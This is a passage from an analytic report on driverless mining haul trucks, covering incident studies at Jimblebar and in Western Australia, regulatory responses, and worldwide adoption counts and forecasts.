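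Sharon Parker, who studies work and technology at Australia's Future of Work Institute, told Evans that people who monitor automated systems can become complacent and lose the skills they need when something goes wrong. Airlines dealt with this by requiring pilots to fly by hand regularly and to practise in simulators. A mine without staffed trucks can't offer its controllers the same practice, and the people who learned the pit by driving in it will eventually retire. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues advise mines to plan for more training than the old jobs required, and to repeat it whenever the system changes.

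### The forecast for 2028

The Mining and Automotive Skills Alliance, an Australian skills body, expects the number of truck drivers to fall by more than 10% by 2028, according to Evans. It expects a similar fall for welders and flame cutters, whose jobs driverless trucks don't replace, so haulage automation is probably not the only cause it has in mind.

A fall of this size could happen with very few redundancies. At the 15% turnover assumed earlier, employers would reach it in less than a year by leaving vacancies unfilled. The 160 jobs at Mining Area C show that companies don't always wait that long, particularly when they convert a whole section of a mine at once.

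## Safety at Jimblebar and in Western Australia's incident records

Jimblebar was the first BHP mine to make its whole truck fleet driverless, and researchers have studied driverless-truck accidents more closely there than anywhere else. In *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022) examined the truck incidents one mine recorded from the 2013/14 financial year to 2017/18, while it was replacing its staffed trucks with driverless ones. They did not name the mine, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify it as Jimblebar.

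The study's counts of injuries and hazards are more useful than its best-known figure, a fall of more than 90% in the rate of truck incidents. That figure doesn't fit the study's other numbers and is probably wrong.

### How the researchers counted incidents

Pascoe read 1,223 reports from the mine's own database and found that 998 involved haul trucks. Staffed trucks were involved in 566 of these and driverless trucks in 432. For each, Pascoe noted what had happened, the hazard behind it, and whether automation had created or changed that hazard. The full paper, in the World Safety Journal (2022), counts a dented truck tray and a driver's sore back as one incident each, so its totals are a poor guide to severity.

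Pascoe's early searches covered only reports filed under health and safety, and missed some driverless-truck incidents that Pascoe already knew about. Staff had filed many of these under "financial", understandably, since a driverless truck that hits an earth bank costs money but hurts nobody. Pascoe added the financial reports, without which the driverless trucks would have looked safer than they were. Companies' published safety figures may leave such incidents out.

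### The fall of 91%

For all trucks together, the study gives yearly rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51 incidents per million hours driven. The 91% fall compares the first year with the last, and nearly all of it happened in the final year.

Over the whole period, the study also reports average rates of 968 incidents per million hours for staffed trucks, 866 for driverless trucks and 921 for the two together. The 921 figure is higher than all five yearly rates it summarises, which is impossible for an average.

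The averages are consistent with one another. They imply about 585,000 hours of staffed driving and 499,000 hours of driverless running, and 998 incidents over that total is 921 per million hours. The final year's rate of 51 per million hours looks much less plausible. A chart in the paper appears to show 121 driverless-truck incidents that year, which at that rate would require 2.4 million hours, or about 270 trucks running every hour of the year. In 2022 BHP still expected to have only about 190 driverless trucks across its Western Australian iron ore mines "in the medium term", according to the mine-safety magazine AMSJ's *Mining giant accelerates automation after fewer accidents*.

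Haight and Burgess-Limerick nevertheless repeat the fall of more than 90%, as do Burgess-Limerick and colleagues. On average, driverless trucks had 11% fewer incidents per hour, which suggests a much smaller benefit. Even this difference could be mostly luck. If the incidents were independent of one another, its 95% range would run from 21% fewer to 1% more.

The study also covers only one mine, which was expanding at the time. The driverless trucks did more of their work in the later years, when staff had more experience and the software had improved, so the comparison partly reflects changes over time.

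### Fewer injuries and more slides

Two large changes nearly cancel out in the total. Staffed trucks had 136 incidents in which someone on or in the truck was injured, mostly in the back, shoulders or neck. Drivers sat for long periods on rough roads, and excavators dropped heavy loads into the trays behind them. There were three injuries on driverless trucks, all to people working on them. One person hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was hurt when a truck's retarder engaged during a test, and a third put a hand into a spinning laser sensor that looked still.

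Those three don't include a water-cart driver hurt in a collision at the same mine in 2014, whom the study presumably counted under another type of incident. With that driver included, the injury rate fell 97%, from about 233 per million hours to 8. This is the study's most convincing result. It doesn't depend much on the study's design, because taking drivers out of the seat prevents the back injuries they would get there.

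Automation moved some of the strain to the control room, where a count of truck incidents would not capture it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite observations of controllers who worked for up to six hours without a break, sometimes because nobody could relieve them.

The most common hazard for staffed trucks was the driver's lack of awareness, which contributed to 140 incidents, or 25% of their incidents. For driverless trucks it was road conditions, which contributed to 116 incidents, or 27%, compared with 32 for staffed trucks. Per hour driven, incidents involving road conditions were about four times as frequent after automation.

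The driverless trucks at Jimblebar could not detect water on the road, so they depended on traction control and on people marking slow zones in the software. A driver can see that a road is wet, slow down and warn others by radio. The trucks braked hard when they lost the network or detected an object, and they could not tell a tumbleweed from a vehicle. In the early days they also braked abruptly from 60 km/h on reaching a 20 km/h zone. On a wet road, any such braking could make a truck slide out of its lane.

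Some of the increase probably comes from better recording. The system detects every time a driverless truck leaves its lane, and such breaches made up 44% of its incidents. In another 31%, the software detected a possible collision. A driver who drifted half a metre out of lane, or braked in good time for a grader, might never have reported it.

### What the companies report

BHP and Rio Tinto report much bigger improvements than 11%, but they count a smaller set of more serious events. Brandon Craig, then head of BHP's iron ore business in Western Australia, told investors in 2022 that Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than BHP's staffed mines. He did not explain whether or how BHP had adjusted for the size of each mine.

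The Jimblebar study gives this claim some support. It lists 135 cases in which another machine struck a staffed truck, and 33 in which a driverless truck struck or was struck by another machine. Per hour driven, the rate was 71% lower for driverless trucks. Both counts come from BHP's own records, but the study compares trucks at the same mine, so differences between mines can't explain its result.

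Laura Tyler, BHP's chief technical officer, gave a still larger figure in AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities*, saying that potentially fatal near misses involving vehicles had fallen by 90% at Jimblebar and Newman. BHP reported a 65% fall in potentially fatal events across all its Western Australian iron ore mines between 2017/18 and 2021/22. It attributed only part of this fall to automation, since it was also fitting anti-collision equipment to its machines.

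Rio Tinto recorded 0.27 near misses between trucks and other objects per million truck hours at its driverless sites and 2.76 at its staffed sites, about ten times as many. Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that most of the driverless sites were in Australia, so the two groups may differ in other ways, such as training or traffic rules. Rio Tinto's threshold for a near miss must also be high, because the software at Jimblebar detected possible collisions about 270 times per million hours, a thousand times the rate at Rio Tinto's driverless sites.

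Caterpillar reported in January 2026 that its driverless trucks had worked "with no reported injuries". The Western Australian regulator doesn't name the maker of the truck that hit the water cart in 2014. If Caterpillar made the truck, the company's statement can be true only if it leaves out minor injuries or injuries to people in other vehicles.

| Source | What it counts | Result for driverless trucks | Compared with |
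|---|---|---|---|
| Pascoe and colleagues | All recorded truck incidents | 11% fewer per hour | Staffed trucks at the same mine |
| BHP (Craig) | Collision incidents | 75% fewer | BHP's staffed mines |
| BHP (Tyler) | Potentially fatal near misses | 90% fewer | Apparently the same mines before automation |
| Rio Tinto | Collision near misses | 90% fewer per truck hour | Rio Tinto's staffed sites |
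| Caterpillar | Reported injuries | None | No comparison |

### The 53 public summaries

Western Australia's regulator publishes short summaries of some of the incidents that mines report to it. Haight, of the University of Pittsburgh, and Burgess-Limerick, of the University of Queensland, found 53 from January 2010 to May 2021 that involved driverless haul trucks.

In eighteen incidents, the largest group, a staffed vehicle entered the stretch of road that the software had reserved for a truck. The truck braked each time, but the vehicles still collided in seven cases. Ten incidents were losses of traction on wet roads, and various mechanical or electrical faults caused another ten.

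A few of the summaries support the case for automation. In January 2018 lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp and blew a tyre apart, damaging the cab. In May that year another truck slid from a wet patch to a dry one, turned about 90 degrees and rolled onto its cab side. Both accidents could have killed a driver. But Haight and Burgess-Limerick suspect that an alert driver would have noticed the wet road and might have prevented some of the slides.

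In March 2019, after heavy rain at Jimblebar, an empty truck lost traction and slid into the path of a loaded one. Mining Technology reports that the trucks were travelling at 14 and 27 km/h, and that BHP had not lowered their speed limit for the rain. Nobody was nearby, but the empty truck could have slid into the path of a pickup with someone in it.

### Changes to the digital map

The 2014 collision happened on a night shift at Jimblebar. WorkSafe WA's *Collision between an autonomous haul truck and manned water cart* describes how a controller sent a driverless truck towards an excavator on the pit floor. The truck had to turn right at an intersection and drive round a loop. The control software included the intersection and the loop, but the intersection had no signs or markings, and nobody had told other drivers about it.

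A water cart was coming the other way. Its driver had a screen that could show the truck's route but did not realise the truck was about to turn. When it did, the driver tried to swerve. The truck detected the water cart but was travelling at about 40 km/h, too fast to stop in time. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

A staffed truck might have made the same turn, but its driver could have seen the water cart and waited, or called on the radio. With no driver in the truck, the mine was relying on the water cart's driver to watch a screen. WorkSafe WA blamed the way the mine planned and assigned roads in its control system. According to the World Safety Journal paper, the industry later added software that predicts where staffed vehicles are heading, so that an autonomous truck can slow down earlier.

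Map errors can also put a machine where nobody expects it. In 2018 an autonomous drill rig crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working, because someone had entered the wrong boundary. It stopped about 15 metres from a staffed drill. At Jimblebar, trucks reversed over earth banks that surveyors had not added to the map. The trucks' sensors detected the banks, but technicians who saw nothing on their screens sometimes cleared the trucks to continue.

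### Lost communications

When the network fails, autonomous vehicles stop automatically. This is usually safe, although braking can make them slide. Restarting is often more dangerous, because people may have moved in the meantime.

At Fortescue's Christmas Creek mine in February 2019, a reversing truck stopped when its connection failed. When the connection returned, the truck's laser sensor detected a parked truck behind it, but it reversed into the parked truck anyway. Fortescue's chief executive said the autonomous system had not failed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick reasonably doubt this, because the truck hit something it had already detected.

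A similar accident at BHP's Goonyella Riverside coal mine in Queensland put a worker at risk. According to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, a driverless truck was in position beside an excavator when communications failed. The excavator's operator lowered the bucket to the ground and left the cab. The network came back as the operator was returning, and the truck began to reverse. The operator could not move the excavator's arm in time, and the truck hit it. The collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder but injured nobody.

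Jacques le Roux, Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, said the accident had not involved an equipment defect. The inspectorate told mines to review how they restart their systems after an outage. A mine could require a controller to confirm that everyone is clear before the trucks move again. The check would lengthen each outage, and a mine with a poor network would have to do it often.

### Mode errors

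A mode error occurs when someone misjudges which state a machine is in. In 2014 a worker riding in a driverless truck to calibrate it accidentally switched it to manual mode. Nobody was steering, and fifteen seconds later the truck ran up an earth bank.

WorkSafe WA's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks during recovery operations* describes the most alarming example, from 29 December 2019. A trailer that provided network coverage had failed, and two trucks had stopped. Two operators went to drive them away manually. Everyone assumed the trucks had lost their connection and couldn't move by themselves.

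In fact the trucks were still connected. They had stopped in "exception" mode because other vehicles nearby had lost their connection, and they were waiting for those vehicles' safety bubbles to clear. To tidy up after the outage, staff began deactivating the disconnected vehicles. When they deactivated the last one, its bubble disappeared and the software treated the road as clear.

Both trucks sounded their horns twice and drove off. One operator got into the cab and took control. The other, who was about to board, stepped out of the way as the truck drove past.

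Every component worked as designed, and the trucks had lights showing their mode. But the operators did not look at the lights, and WorkSafe WA suggests that earlier network failures had made them less wary. The trucks could not detect a person about to climb aboard. The safeguard was a procedure that required people to suspend a truck before approaching it, and it failed when they thought the truck was already disabled.

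Switching a truck to manual can also be hazardous. In 2018 a worker restarted a stopped truck on a ramp and drove it into the path of a passing driverless truck. The restarted truck had not yet begun broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab warned the driver of the delay.

### Over-trust

In January 2018 a driverless truck was turning right at an intersection when a pickup approached from the opposite direction. The truck stopped. The pickup's driver was supposed to give way but drove on, passing less than 10 metres in front of the truck, and did not report the incident.

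Haight and Burgess-Limerick doubt that anyone could miss a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver probably expected the truck to stop and took advantage of that. This would be over-trust, where people take bigger risks because a safety system usually protects them. The summary doesn't include the driver's own account, so over-trust is only a likely explanation.

If it is right, some of the safety benefit could wear off as people get used to the trucks. Because a driverless truck always gives way, drivers learn that they can safely cut in front of it. Haight and Burgess-Limerick consider it plausible that somebody could die when a driver with this habit cuts in on a wet road. A mine could test how common the habit is by checking whether drivers leave smaller gaps after a few years of working with driverless trucks.

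Supervisors can also trust automation too much or have too much to watch. At the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in 2019, a trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers. While the trainee was trying to diagnose a fault on one, another reversed into an excavator and kept pushing against it for about 14 seconds. The trainee's screen showed the second bulldozer only in a small side panel. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

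### Escondida and the search for a death

BHP finished introducing 33 driverless trucks at part of its Escondida copper mine in Chile in July 2025. In August a union there reported that one of the trucks had collided with a shovel and another had overturned, according to Reuters' *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents* (2025). The union said both accidents happened in August, but BHP said one had happened in March. Neither the union nor BHP reported any injuries.

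BHP said it had "totally eliminated" people's exposure when trucks move material in the pit. The union's leader, Patricio Tapia, replied that workers still maintain the roads there. The union has often clashed with BHP, but every driverless mine does still need this work.

None of the regulators, companies or unions mentioned here has confirmed a death involving a driverless haul truck. On 24 July 2026 a worker died when a haul truck and a pickup collided before dawn at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, but the summary in Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine* (2026) doesn't specify whether the truck had a driver.

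Deaths involving staffed trucks are also rare, so even a record of no deaths with autonomous trucks would be limited evidence that they are safer. Western Australia had five fatal haul-truck accidents between 2000 and 2012. Assuming it had 1,000 staffed trucks on average, that is one fatal accident for every 2,600 years of truck operation.

Komatsu's and Caterpillar's driverless trucks have hauled more than 21 billion tonnes. At the yearly output of trucks at Roy Hill or Gaby, that took between 4,800 and 6,800 truck-years. Staffed trucks would have had about two fatal accidents in that time, with a 7% to 16% chance of having none by luck. If Western Australia had 2,000 staffed trucks, rather than the number assumed here, that chance rises to between 27% and 40%. So an absence of fatal accidents would suggest that driverless trucks kill fewer people, but would not prove it.

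### How regulators responded

Western Australia published its code of practice for autonomous mining in 2015, the year after the water-cart collision. Under the code, each mine should identify its own hazards and prefer strong controls, such as keeping driverless and staffed machines apart, over procedures and protective clothing. The code doesn't prescribe exactly how to do this. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior inspector who helped set up the system, argued that this approach lets the technology keep developing.

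The approach relies on mines foreseeing what could go wrong. The code offered little guidance on rain beyond a general statement about suspending work in bad weather. After the 2019 collision at Jimblebar, the regulator issued BHP an improvement notice to prevent a repeat. It has also published reports on individual accidents so that other mines can learn from them.

Australia's Mining Monthly reports that an international industry group based in Canada copied the code's approach. Martin Ralph, then Western Australia's chief inspector of mines, told the magazine that the state was reviewing the code to bring it into line with its newer workplace-safety law and changes in technology.

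Burgess-Limerick and colleagues think that the code and similar guidelines pay too little attention to how people work with the machines. They want mines to require suppliers to provide a plan for this when they sell a system, covering screens, workload and training. The accidents support their view, though specialists in human factors might be expected to hold it. Repeatedly, information that would have prevented a collision was somewhere in the system but did not reach the person who needed it. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues also report that manufacturers tell mines little about what has changed in each software update, which makes new faults harder to find.

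Queensland likewise leaves mines to design their own procedures, which its inspectors then audit. After the Goonyella accident, Jason Hill of the Mining and Energy Union called for the state's coal-mine safety law to cover driverless machines explicitly. He wanted a ban on vehicles operating while a worker is on the ground in the area. Strictly applied, this rule would have prevented both the Goonyella collision and the near miss during boarding. It would also stop production whenever someone got out to clear a rock, which may be why regulators leave the details to the mines.

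### What the missing data would show

Pascoe's doctoral thesis, *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), was the first evaluation of its kind and came twelve years after the first commercial fleets started work. Researchers still can't calculate an accident rate for Western Australia because the public incident summaries don't include the hours trucks worked.

Without those hours, the public summaries can't show whether driverless trucks are getting safer, or whether they are safer than staffed ones. Suppose 5 driverless trucks had one reported incident in a year, and 350 had 20 in a later year (the incident counts are invented). Total incidents would have risen twentyfold while incidents per truck fell by 71%.

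The summaries also cover only a small share of incidents. Jimblebar alone recorded 432 driverless-truck incidents in five years, while the public file has 53 for the whole state in more than eleven years. Most of the Jimblebar incidents were probably too minor to report to the regulator. A mine that reports more carefully than its neighbours will look more dangerous.

Counting how often a staffed vehicle comes close to a moving driverless truck may measure exposure better than truck hours do, because the people at risk are mostly in other vehicles. At South Flank, 41 driverless trucks share the mine with about 185 other machines. If the mine doubled the number of pickups in the pit, encounters would become more common even if the trucks' hours stayed the same. The traffic-control software already tracks the positions of the trucks and the staffed vehicles.

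There is even less evidence from outside Australia. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 American injury and near-miss reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment. They could find detailed descriptions of such incidents only in Australia, but most of the trucks in GlobalData's count are in China.

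## How long adoption took across the cases

GlobalData counted 5,684 trucks in July 2026. Seven in ten of them had been added to the count since November 2023, almost sixteen years after Komatsu delivered the first fleet to the Gaby mine. By that measure, mines were slow to adopt a product that worked. But EACON went from its first deployment to 1,000 active trucks in four and a half years, and BHP converted the whole South Flank fleet in less than a year and a half.

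### Four lags compared

The table compares early adopters with later ones. Development time starts with Caterpillar's tests in about 1989 and Komatsu's trial in 1995. For CiDi, it starts with the company's founding, because CiDi could not have had a prototype before then.

| Lag | Earlier cases | Later cases |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype to first commercial fleet | Caterpillar, about 24 years; Komatsu, about 13 | CiDi, at most 5 years |
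| First fleet to most of a leading firm's trucks | Rio Tinto, 13–14 years | Fortescue, at most 8 years |
| Start to finish of one site's conversion | Jimblebar, about 4 years | Daunia, under 2 years; South Flank, about 1.5; Bagdad, about 2.5; Roy Hill, nearly 6 |
| First fleet to 1% of all trucks | World, 14–15 years | China, about 4.5 years |
| First fleet to 4% of all trucks | World, about 18 years | China, about 6 years |

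Development time fell the most, since CiDi started after others had shown that driverless haulage worked.

Conversion time depends more on the supplier's experience than on when the conversion began. Jimblebar received one of Caterpillar's first two commercial fleets in 2013 and became fully driverless four years later. When BHP began automating South Flank, Komatsu had been selling its system for more than a decade. Mining Technology reports that BHP launched the programme at the start of 2022, began converting trucks that April and finished just over a year later, which BHP says was ahead of schedule and under budget. Roy Hill, whose supplier was still developing its product, started before South Flank and finished after it.

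No mine in the table took much less than a year and a half, though. Luck Stone had only four trucks, and they still took 23 months to start work. Networks, training and new procedures take time whatever the size of the fleet, and the dates show no sign that this minimum is shrinking.

A large company takes much longer to automate than any one of its mines because it converts them a few at a time. If a company with ten mines converts two at a time and each pair takes two years, it needs ten years. BHP started running its first driverless trucks at Jimblebar in 2013 and was still converting part of Mining Area C in 2026.

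Fortescue moved faster. It became the first commercial user of Caterpillar's system in 2012, and Robarts reports that it had more than 160 driverless trucks by 2020. Mining Technology gives 193 for 2022, and AusIMM gives 190 for 2025. So the fleet reached most of its 2025 size within eight years and then levelled off.

Rio Tinto's driverless trucks probably reached half of its fleet in 2022 or 2023, though this date is less certain. The BBC reported more than 360 driverless trucks, 84% of the fleet, which implies a total of about 430. GlobalData counted 187 driverless trucks at the company in May 2022, or 43% of that total. If GlobalData missed some trucks, the date could be slightly earlier.

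### World counts and growth rates

GlobalData has published the only series of worldwide counts that covers several years, and many other figures derive from it. For example, Burgess-Limerick and colleagues cite a total of 1,070 for 2022. This is almost certainly GlobalData's 1,068, rounded, since both totals come with the same annual growth, Australian total and forecast.

Mining Technology reported GlobalData's first two counts in the table below, and Pearcey gives the world total for November 2023 in *Surface mining*. Subtracting China from the totals shows that adoption went quite differently there than in the rest of the world.

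| Date | World | China | Outside China |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | 476 | not given | not given |
| May 2021 | 769 | not given | not given |
| May 2022 | 1,068 | 69 | 999 |
| November 2023 | 1,704 | 326 | 1,378 |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 1,518 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,742 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | 1,841 |

The number of autonomous mining trucks worldwide grew by 84% in the year to July 2025 and by 48% in the following year. At those rates, it would double in about 14 and 21 months respectively (the doubling time in years is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where g is the annual growth rate). Outside China, the number grew by 15% and then 6%, for doubling times of about 5 and 12.5 years. China accounted for 95% of the trucks added in the second year.

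Counting trucks exaggerates the growth in hauling capacity, because Chinese trucks are small. Assuming each truck carries 90 tonnes in China and 290 tonnes elsewhere, world capacity grew by 41% in the first year and 27% in the second. China has 68% of the trucks but, on the same assumptions, only 39% of the capacity.

### Whether growth outside China has slowed

A fall from 15% to 6% would matter because it could mean that driverless haulage is running out of suitable mines outside China. The fall can be checked against Komatsu's and Caterpillar's own totals, since these two companies supply most of the driverless trucks outside China.

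Komatsu (2024) reported more than 750 autonomous trucks commissioned by the end of July 2024, and Komatsu (2026) announced the thousandth in April 2026. That is an increase of about 145 trucks a year. Judging by the regions the company lists, none of them are in China.

Caterpillar's fleet has grown less evenly. The company had 100 driverless trucks in 2017, according to International Mining's *Caterpillar sets out to hit over 2,000 autonomous mining trucks by 2030* (2025). Caterpillar (2020) reported more than 275 in April 2020, and the fleet had passed 550 by September 2022. Growth then slowed, with only 140 more trucks by the end of 2024. But the fleet grew 20% in 2025, from 690 to 827, according to InvestMETS's *Caterpillar powers on* (2026).

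Interpolating between these dates, and assuming that both companies kept up their recent pace until July 2026, gives a combined total to compare with GlobalData's:

| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalData, outside China | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Komatsu and Caterpillar (estimated) | about 1,415 | about 1,665 | about 1,945 |

The manufacturers' combined total grew by about 18% and then 17%, with no sign of a slowdown. By July 2026 it was higher than GlobalData's count for all manufacturers outside China, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

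Scrapped trucks can explain only part of the difference. Komatsu's total includes them, but about 180 trucks would have had to leave service in a single year to reduce the manufacturers' growth to GlobalData's figure of 99. Few of Komatsu's trucks are old enough to have been scrapped, since the fleets at Gaby and Rio Tinto had only about 75 between them at the end of 2014. Caterpillar's figures cover only trucks in operation, yet its 2025 increase alone was larger than GlobalData's for all makers in the year to July 2026.

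Revisions to the counts are a likelier explanation. GlobalData counted 975 trucks in Australia in May 2023 but only 882 that November, even though mining companies there were still adding them. Some of the 93 missing trucks may have left service, but GlobalData probably removed trucks it had counted by mistake. A correction of the same size in 2026 would have hidden nearly half the growth outside China, and the reported increase would have been 11% without it.

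Autonomous-ready trucks could also distort the growth rate, even though the definition stayed the same. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) and GlobalData's 2026 summary both include them, so a truck is counted once it is fitted for autonomy, and the total doesn't rise when it later starts driving itself. In October 2025, Roy Hill had 18 trucks that were fitted but not yet driving themselves. For the driverless fleet outside China to have kept growing at 15%, at least 138 trucks must have been at that stage in July 2025, and all of them must have started driving themselves within the year. That is possible, but it would require almost eight times as many trucks as Roy Hill had waiting.

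Some evidence points to a slowdown. Epiroc's installed base of driverless machines, which includes drills and underground equipment as well as trucks, grew by 21% in 2024 (AusIMM) and by 13% in 2025 (Singh 2026, *Autonomous Mining Equipment*). According to International Mining, conversions of large single-brand fleets are becoming scarcer because Caterpillar and Komatsu have already done many of them. Caterpillar's next big projects include more than 90 trucks of mixed makes at two South American iron ore mines.

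Growth outside China was probably between 10% and 17% in the year to July 2026, which implies a doubling time of roughly four and a half to seven years. The 6% figure relies on one compiler's series and conflicts with what the two main suppliers say they delivered.

### The share of all equipment

Robarts' estimate of 4.2% for 2025 combines several kinds of equipment. A share of surface haul trucks alone is easier to interpret, but it requires a count of all such trucks worldwide, and those counts vary even more than counts of driverless trucks.

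GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* (2025) estimates that mines had 216,615 active surface machines at the end of 2025, counting trucks, excavators, shovels, loaders, bulldozers and graders. The previous edition gave 155,976 for a year earlier. GlobalData expects growth of about 2%, so the fleet cannot have grown by 39% that year. Asia-Pacific accounts for almost the whole increase, and its share of all machines, including idle ones, rose from 45% to 60% between editions. GlobalData seems to have found many more machines in Asia, most likely in China.

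Trucks make up 62% of the newer total, or about 134,000, so the 5,684 driverless and autonomous-ready trucks are 4.2% of the world's surface mining trucks. This matches Robarts' figure by coincidence. The share would be about 6% with the older fleet estimate, or with the newer one if China has the 6,300 driverless trucks estimated from sales figures rather than the 3,843 that GlobalData found. A fair estimate for mid-2026 is 4–6% of trucks and 3–4% of all large surface machines, since driverless versions of the other machines are still rare.

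Other sources use much smaller totals. North American Mining's *Diesel-less future?* (2022) gives roughly 52,000 active mining trucks, and ABB's *Accelerating the electrification of heavy vehicles* (2026) gives 28,000 haul trucks. ABB probably counts only large trucks. According to Mining Technology, 29% of the 94,207 mining trucks active in 2023, or about 27,000, carried more than 100 tonnes. Most driverless trucks outside China are in this class, and they make up nearly 7% of it.

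Australia is well ahead of the world average in the share of its surface mining trucks that are driverless or autonomous-ready. Mining Technology reports that the country had 1,024 such trucks in July 2025, about 17% of the estimated 5,994 surface mining trucks it had in 2024. GlobalData's David Kurtz put the share more cautiously at "well over 10%". The share falls to just under 10% when bulldozers, excavators and other machines are included. GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Surface Blasthole Drills in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) lists another 166 drills in Australia that are driverless or equipped for autonomous operation, out of 426 worldwide.

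Driverless trucks probably now make up a larger share of the truck fleet in China than in the rest of the world. If trucks are 62% of the machines in every region, about 80,000 trucks work in Asia-Pacific, which GlobalData defines without Australia, and about 54,000 work elsewhere. China has only some of the 80,000, so its 3,843 driverless trucks are at least 4.8% of its fleet. The rest of the world has at least 54,000 trucks, so its 1,841 driverless ones are at most 3.4%. A separate estimate puts China's fleet at nearly 100,000 trucks, which would make its share about 4%, still higher than elsewhere.

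### Why early counts cannot fix the ceiling

The logistic curve introduced earlier has three unknowns: a speed, a midpoint and a ceiling. Three counts taken a year apart, a, b and c, are therefore enough to solve for the ceiling:

K = b(ab + bc − 2ac) / (b² − ac)

The formula gives a ceiling of 1,581 trucks when applied to the counts for May 2020, 2021 and 2022, but GlobalData counted almost 1,600 in May 2023. A forecaster who used the curve in 2022 would have expected growth to slow just before the technology's fastest expansion.

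A curve fitted to the counts for July 2024, 2025 and 2026 has a ceiling of about 8,200. But if the last count is 10% too low, the ceiling rises to 13,500, and if it is 10% too high, the ceiling falls to 6,000. GlobalData's errors in China alone are probably larger than that. The estimate depends on how quickly growth is slowing, which a small counting error can change a great deal.

A longer series would reduce the effect of counting errors, but it would not help if the ceiling moved. In 2020, a reasonable forecaster might have assumed that only trucks of more than 100 tonnes were worth automating, which would have put the ceiling at about 27,000. Chinese suppliers then made automation profitable on 90-tonne trucks, and most of the world's 134,000 trucks became possible candidates. Quarry trucks would raise the number further, since GlobalData's equipment total excludes quarries.

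### How past forecasts performed

In May 2022, GlobalData expected the world total to exceed 1,800 by the end of 2025. The count passed that level by July 2024 and, assuming steady growth between the July counts, reached about 4,600 by the end of 2025. The total outside China at that date was about 1,780, so the forecast was very close for the mines GlobalData knew about but missed nearly all the growth in China.

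| Forecast | World outcome | Outcome outside China |
|---|---|---|
| 2022: over 1,800 trucks by the end of 2025 | about 4,600 | about 1,780 |
| 2024: at least 300 more trucks by 2026 | about 2,500 more | about 265 more |
| 2025: close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030 | 5,000 passed around March 2026 | 1,841 in July 2026 |

Kurtz based the 2024 forecast on mining companies' announced plans and called it a minimum. It too was nearly right outside China. The 2025 forecast proved wrong soonest, even though GlobalData had already seen China's count almost quadruple in a year. Singh was still repeating the 2025 forecast in December 2026, months after the total had passed 5,000.

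Forecasts for individual companies were often too high. In 2021, Mining Technology forecast that BHP would add 375 driverless trucks by the end of 2023. BHP had 175 in May 2021 and 368 in November 2023, an increase of roughly half the forecast. Rio Tinto planned to add 100 during 2021 and 2022, but its count rose only from 184 in May 2021 to 187 in May 2022.

The 2022 forecast was close outside China partly by luck. BHP's plans for up to 500 driverless trucks were among the main additions behind the forecast, but BHP had only 360 in July 2025. Chile was not among those main additions, and its count rose from 33 driverless trucks to 208. Published plans show what established buyers intend, usually with an optimistic date, but leave out companies that have not announced anything.

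Caterpillar aims to triple its fleet from 690 trucks by 2030, which requires growth of 20% a year, the same rate it achieved in 2025. That rate gets harder to sustain as the fleet grows, and the company now has to add about 250 trucks a year, up from 137 in 2025. It hopes many of the buyers will be quarries and mines with mixed fleets.

A large order can also add fewer driverless trucks to a fleet than its size suggests. Fortescue has agreed to buy 360 driverless electric trucks from the manufacturer Liebherr by 2030, but it already runs about 190 driverless trucks. If the new trucks replace any of those, its driverless fleet will grow by less than 360.

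### Which causes mattered most

Fleet size appears to explain the most variation in how long adoption took, followed by the cost of drivers relative to trucks, site conditions, policy and ownership. This ranking is a judgement based on a few cases in which several causes changed together.

One reason to think fleet size matters is that it separates early from late adopters even within one country, where wages and rules are similar. Nick Jenkins, a director of the network company Streamline Connect, says in Evans's *Australia* that mainly the largest mining companies use driverless equipment at scale, and that smaller ones hold back largely because of the initial cost. Amit Kumar of GlobalData adds that smaller companies also doubt the technology's reliability. That worry is sensible for a mine with ten trucks, which has less spare capacity when a system stops. The payback example for the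 Pilbara also favoured large fleets.

Labour costs help explain why Australia overtook Chile. Chile had the first commercial fleet and some of the world's largest copper mines, but only 18 driverless trucks in May 2021, when Australia had 561. The cost of flying drivers to the Pilbara might account for the gap, which is too wide to be explained by fleet size. Chile's older pits and Codelco's slow progress probably contributed too. Wages can't be the whole explanation, because adoption hasn't been slow in China, where wages are low and trucks are cheap.

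Site conditions matter a great deal in comparisons between surface and underground mines, because loading is still hard to automate underground. They matter less among surface mines, since the same kinds of system work in the Australian desert, the Canadian oil sands and Inner Mongolia despite very different weather. Poor roads and networks can delay a project, but a company with enough trucks can afford to improve both.

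Policy is the hardest cause to rank. In Australia the rules mostly followed adoption. Evans dates New South Wales' guidelines to 2020 and Queensland's to 2022, and by May 2022 BHP already had 129 trucks at two Queensland mines. China's targets may have mattered much more, but they coincided with falling prices and successful trials. If the targets were the main reason for China's expansion, policy would rank first for the world count, though not for the other countries.

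Whether a company is state-owned or private predicts little by itself. State-owned Codelco bought the first fleet and then took many years to automate its older mines, and in GlobalData's 2026 ranking the private company Guanghui has more driverless trucks than the state-owned CHN Energy. How a mine pays for its trucks may matter more than who owns the mine. Caterpillar, like EACON in China, offered the South American buyer a contract that replaced much of the initial investment with running costs. Such contracts reduce the advantage of large companies, so fleet size may explain less of the variation in future.

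## How fast AI agents are spreading and what forecasters expect

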